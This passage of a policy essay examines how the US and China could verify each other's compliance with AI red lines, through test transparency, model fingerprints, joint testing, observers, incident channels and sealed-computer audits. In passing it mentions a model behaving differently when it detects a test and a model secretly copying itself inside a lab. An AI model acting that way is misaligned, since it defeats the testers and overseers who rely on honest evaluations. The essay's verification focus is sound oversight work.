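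They judged verification research to be one of the safer subjects, because verification usually confirms a claim the other side has already made. An inspector who confirms how much computing a training run used does not learn how to build a better model. Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents, are also fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know.

Bucknall and colleagues found more risk in sharing evaluations, because testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks.

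One proposal is for rivals to work together on evaluating less sensitive matters, such as false or biased content. This would be safer, but neither government would learn much about whether the other keeps to the red lines. A US-China exchange on weapons tests would be much more useful but much harder to arrange.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. American AI safety researchers are also used to working with Chinese colleagues, and since 2017 have written more papers with them than with researchers from any other foreign country.

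### Publishing test methods and pass marks

The least intrusive measure is for a regulator to publish how it tests models. It would state what the model had to do, how many attempts it got, who graded the answers and what score counted as a failure. Officials in the rival state could then see whether "passed" meant that a model failed to break into a network in ten attempts or in a thousand.

If a regulator publishes its test methods and pass marks, the other state can interpret the results more easily and outside scientists can point out bad tests. A regulator that has published a strict pass mark will also find it harder to excuse a favoured company. But a published method gives no evidence about a model the regulator never sees, so it barely helps with state-ordered breaches.

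The main danger of transparency is that the regulator reveals too much. If it publishes its test questions, developers can train their models on them, and a weapon-maker may learn something from a question about how to fix a failed step in making a pathogen. The regulator can avoid most of this danger by publishing the procedure and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret.

Governments already publish some of their testing methods. China's filing standard sets out its pass marks, and Britain's AI Security Institute describes its hacking tests in detail, but the NSA's tests remain classified. Bessent expects a private exchange of testing methods from the US-China dialogue. That would be easier to agree on than publication, but independent scientists could not then check the methods for mistakes.

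### Identifying the model that the regulator tested

A score means little if nobody knows which model was tested. A regulator could solve part of this problem by reporting results separately for each model and attaching a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the parameters from the code.

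A developer that gave its regulator a tame version of a model and used another could then be caught if an inspector or a court later obtained the model in use, because its code would not match the one in the report. The code would also show whether the company had retrained the model since the test.

Anyone can check the code of an open-weight model, and Hugging Face already displays these codes for large files. Outsiders can't compute a closed model's code until someone gives them access to the file. The code changes when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, even if the model behaves almost the same as before, so regulators would need a rule about which changes require a new test. They would also need a record of the filters and instructions around the model, because the code covers only the file.

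The fingerprint reveals almost nothing, but the scores could reveal information that criminals might use to choose a model and competitors might use in their advertising. A regulator could reduce the risk of criminal use by giving a company time to fix a fault before publishing the result.

Regulators could use the same method to protect their test questions. Before testing, a regulator would publish a code computed from the file of questions. In a later dispute, it could show the file to a few agreed experts, who would recompute the code and confirm that nobody had swapped in easier questions. This would fit what Bucknall and colleagues call "verifiable audits", in which outsiders can confirm that reported results are accurate. They consider methods for such audits a suitable subject for international research.

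### Exchanging results on shared tests

American and Chinese regulators could also agree on a set of tests, run them on their own countries' models and exchange the results. They would then at least be measuring the same things. Two free software packages for running tests already exist: Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can probably share this kind of general software without sharing their most sensitive methods.

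Neither regulator would want to share its results first, because the other could adjust its own figures after seeing them. To prevent this, each would add random text to its results, so that the other could not guess them, and send a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the whole file. Once both fingerprints had arrived, they would exchange the files. Each could then check the other's file against its fingerprint to confirm that nothing had changed, although either could have invented its results from the start.

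The regulators could include open-weight models in the test results they exchange, to discourage fabrication. A government that reported a false score for one of these models would risk being caught, since its rival could download the model and repeat the test. That government could still lie about closed models, which only its own regulator could test.

The scores of closed models would be the sensitive part. American results might show Beijing how far ahead the best American models were, and Chinese results might show Washington how well its chip controls were working. The regulators could tell each other only whether a model passed, but they would then miss a model close to the limit and likely to cross it after its next update.

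### The same model in two laboratories

In a joint test, both sides' institutes would download the same open-weight model, test it separately and compare their results. This would show how the institutes' testing differs as well as how the model behaves. Because the model is already public, neither institute would have to reveal a company's secrets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI and a Chinese institute each draw 200 dangerous requests at random from an agreed pool. The model refuses 184 of CAISI's requests, or 92 per cent, and 180 of the Chinese institute's, or 90 per cent. The results differ by 2 percentage points, but each institute could have drawn slightly easier or harder requests by chance. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary for that reason:

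√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.029

The standard error is about 2.9 points, which is larger than the difference. Two institutes using identical methods would see a gap of at least 2 points about half the time, so the difference doesn't need an explanation beyond chance.

If the model instead refuses only 150 of the Chinese institute's requests, or 75 per cent, the gap is 17 percentage points. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the results are 4.7 standard errors apart. Chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million, so the two tests must have differed in some way.

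If two institutes report different refusal rates for the same model, the explanation might be innocent. One institute may have counted a vague answer as a refusal, translated the requests badly or set the model to give more varied answers. The institutes could exchange 50 transcripts and grade each other's. If they graded the same answers differently, they would need a clearer definition of refusal. If they agreed on every answer, they could compare their settings and check that both had downloaded the same version. No one should accuse either institute of dishonesty before these checks are done.

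Agreement between the two institutes would also be limited evidence. With 200 requests each, a real difference of less than about 6 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 2,000 each, the gap between 92 and 90 per cent would be about 2.2 standard errors and worth investigating. Both institutes might make the same mistake, such as failing to notice that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

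A joint test mainly makes each state more confident that the other's testers are competent. That confidence can extend to the testers' reports on closed commercial models, but not to military models the testers never see. Joint testing would expose some of each institute's methods, so the testers might use only published techniques.

### The international network's joint tests

Safety institutes have tried joint exercises. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member and took no part in the network's first three exercises.

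American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used both Inspect and Moonshot to test its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results, even among institutes that trusted one another. An American and a Chinese institute should therefore expect some disagreement in their first joint test.

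The second exercise, in February 2025, involved all the network's founding members except the United States. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also found that AI grading varied in reliability, so people needed to check it.

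A model might refuse a request in English and answer the same request in Chinese, so American testers working mainly in English and Chinese testers working mainly in Chinese could both report honestly and reach opposite conclusions about it.

The same nine members carried out a third exercise in July 2025, on AI agents. They looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and focused on improving the tests rather than ranking the models. The cyberattack tests came closest to testing a red line. None of the three exercises measured whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

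Closer allies have gone further. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's closed o1 model together before its release and published their results in December 2024. The joint test required OpenAI's consent and more trust between governments than Washington and Beijing have. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a joint exercise may give each partner privileged access to the other's test systems and to the model, and that a hostile partner could tamper with them.

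### Peer review of the regulator

In a peer review, experts from other countries visit a regulator and assess how it works. For AI, they might choose several models from the past year and follow each one through the regulator's files, from the company's first submission to the final decision. They would interview the testers separately from their managers and ask whether anyone had overruled the testers' findings.

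Reviewing the regulator itself makes its findings about developers more useful as evidence, because the reviewers can see whether officials have the skill and legal power to discover a company's lie. It helps a little against state-ordered breaches too. If the reviewers learn that the regulator may not examine anything belonging to the defence ministry, the rival at least knows that the regulator's clean reports don't cover the ministry's systems.

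The reviewers could take away company secrets, and a list of the regulator's weaknesses would help any developer that wanted to evade it. A regulator might therefore let the reviewers read the most sensitive files only on its own premises, and publish only a shorter version of their findings.

Both governments have accepted such reviews of their nuclear safety regulators. The IAEA organises them at a country's invitation. Teams of foreign experts visited both China and the United States in 2010, and both countries later invited a team back to see what had changed. The visits covered the safety of civilian power stations, so the reviewers did not have to judge whether either government was honest about its weapons. They are still a good precedent for a review of how the CAC or CAISI tests commercial models.

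A voluntary review would be easier to start than the kind SCSP proposes, which carries market penalties, but a government could stop inviting reviewers as soon as they found something embarrassing.

### Observers from a third country

If Washington does not want Chinese officials at CAISI's tests, it might accept Singaporean or Swiss ones. The observers would watch the testers load the model, run the agreed tests and record the scores, then tell Beijing whether the written report matched what they had seen. Other observers would do the same in China for Washington.

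Observers would make it harder for a government to alter a company's bad result after the test. They would need to understand AI well enough to notice a trick, such as testers quietly switching on an extra filter. They would also have to protect what they learned, because either rival might try to recruit them or break into their computers. They could do little about a model ordered by the state unless the government invited them to its test.

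The United States and China have used third-country observers before. The 1953 Korean armistice, which Chinese and American commanders signed, set up a commission of officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Its teams watched ports in North and South Korea to check that neither side was bringing in additional weapons. The American-led command in the South accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North. In 1956 it ended the teams' work in the South, which left the commission in place but with much less to inspect.

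Each side had chosen two of the four countries, so each could easily see the other's choices as partisan. AI negotiators might do better to require both governments to approve every observer, though this would leave fewer candidates, since a country with good AI testers often has close ties to one of the rivals. Singapore is an obvious possibility because it has led joint tests and works with both rivals.

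### Protected channels for staff

A developer's engineers usually know about a breach before any regulator does. Among other methods, Baker and colleagues propose a protected reporting channel. Engineers could use it to report a breach confidentially, and employers who retaliated would be punished. California's AI law already protects some whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025.

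A domestic reporting channel helps when a company breaches a red line, because an engineer's report goes to a regulator that probably wants to know. It is much less useful if the government ordered the breach, since the report may go to the people who gave the order. The engineer would then need to reach an international body or another government, and might have to leave the country to be safe.

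A forbidden model is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance of at least one report that year is about 39 per cent if 500 people know and about 5 per cent if 50 do. A government can reduce the risk of a report by keeping the team small, although a small team may take longer to build the model.

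Negotiators would find it very hard to agree on an international channel. Beijing and Washington would each see it as a route for espionage, because a secure website that accepts a report about a pathogen model could also accept stolen parameters or trade secrets. An international body could reduce this risk by accepting only short written accounts, which its staff would investigate without passing them on. It would also have to deal with false reports from people with a grudge or from a rival's intelligence service.

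### Incident notification

Under the other measures, a regulator mostly reports on tests, while incident notification requires a government to tell its rival when something has gone wrong. Soon after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set out a plan for a channel for these notifications in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

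The proposal defines an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include the theft of a powerful model and an AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not count. Each government would decide for itself whether to send a notice, and neither would have to do anything in response.

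In one version of the plan, the US State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with help from the CAC. Diplomats could then pass on messages quickly while specialists explained what they meant. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments are especially likely to cut military contacts during a political dispute. Calls on the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries also need 48 hours' notice.

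Karson and Koh want officials to exchange routine messages between emergencies so that using the channel becomes a habit. They recall that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A better telephone line would not ensure that somebody answered in a future emergency.

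Their channel deliberately excludes hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. This makes it more likely to survive, because officials would not use it to trade accusations, but it also means the channel cannot help with a state-ordered breach. The two governments might discuss such a breach through their armed forces instead. In September they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

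Incident notices could become good evidence about company breaches. A government that admits to an embarrassing incident gives its rival some reason to believe its other reports. The rival can also compare the notices it receives with the incidents it discovers on its own. If American officials traced ten serious incidents to Chinese models in a year and Beijing had told them about eight, a lack of notices would be somewhat better evidence that no serious incident had occurred than if Beijing had told them about only one.

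A government is more likely to report what its rival would discover anyway. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later. Foreign victims would notice many AI cyberattacks, but a model that secretly copied itself inside a Chinese or American laboratory might leave no sign abroad.

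A notice could also reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it, so the sender might leave out the technical details at first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments start by agreeing on a definition of an incident and deciding what information each type of report should contain. Karson and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for collecting incident reports, which limits what either government could pass on. They would begin anyway, because they expect the risks to grow faster than those systems.

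Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel of this general kind, but Bessent gave no start date when he described it in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

### Confirming a test without seeing the model

Inspections have always given governments information that helps them judge compliance, but also information useful to their spies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

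Secure computing could separate the two kinds of information. An article in Lawfare points out that a human inspector notices and remembers all sorts of things, whereas engineers can write a program that keeps and sends out only what the job requires. Both sides can read the program beforehand. A test of an American model for Chinese officials might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a test program, and each side's experts inspect its code.
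2. The developer loads its model into a sealed computer, which computes the model's fingerprint.
3. The Chinese side sends in its questions in encrypted form, so that the developer cannot read them.
4. The computer runs the test and deletes the questions and answers.
5. It releases only the agreed result and the fingerprints of the model and the program, with a digital signature that Chinese officials can check.

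Beijing would learn whether the model passed the test without receiving the model or its answers. The developer would not learn the questions, so it could not train a later model on them. Neither side would have to trust the other's regulator to report the score accurately.

Engineers have shown that parts of this can work. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The partners were on good terms, so the demonstration does not show that the method would work if a government tried to cheat.

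Both rivals would have to trust the sealed computer. Its signature depends on a secret key inside a chip, and whoever designed the chip might have kept a copy. Chinese and American officials would each suspect a chip designed in the other's country. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a government helping to develop such a system could hide a backdoor in it and then fake compliance. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws. Mathematical methods can also prove that a computer ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data, which would reduce the need to trust the chip. For large models, however, producing such a proof takes far more computing than the test itself.

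The online post *If you can't trust then verify* sets out a broader plan for agreements between states that do not trust each other at all, though it says many parts still need extensive work.

Secure computing could even help with military models, because a defence ministry might let a sealed computer test a secret model that it would never show to a foreigner. But the ministry would have to admit that the model existed, and a government that had ordered a forbidden model would not submit it for testing.

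Some promises also concern what people do with a model, which a test cannot show. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A sealed computer could record whether a model requested permission during an exercise, but it could not confirm that a general had read the request before approving it, or that the army would use the same settings in a war.

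### An exchange between verification experts

Nuclear experts have spent decades on similar problems. In their September 2026 newsletter, Panda and his co-author James McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange", arguing that AI verification researchers and people with nuclear experience need to talk more. They also want technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and recommend assembling technical advisers. Nuclear experts could warn AI researchers about problems that are easy to miss on paper, such as two governments using the same word for different things.

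Experts on both sides could also try out their equipment before negotiators depend on it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not brought it into force, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. After the joint experiment they agreed on new rules for verification, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

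An AI version could be much cheaper. American and Chinese engineers could each build a sealed test computer, load the same small open-weight model onto it, and spend several months trying to make the other side's machine certify a false score. Neither country would have to expose a secret model. The work would concern verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. If the engineers succeeded in cheating, both governments would learn about the flaw before relying on the machine for anything important.
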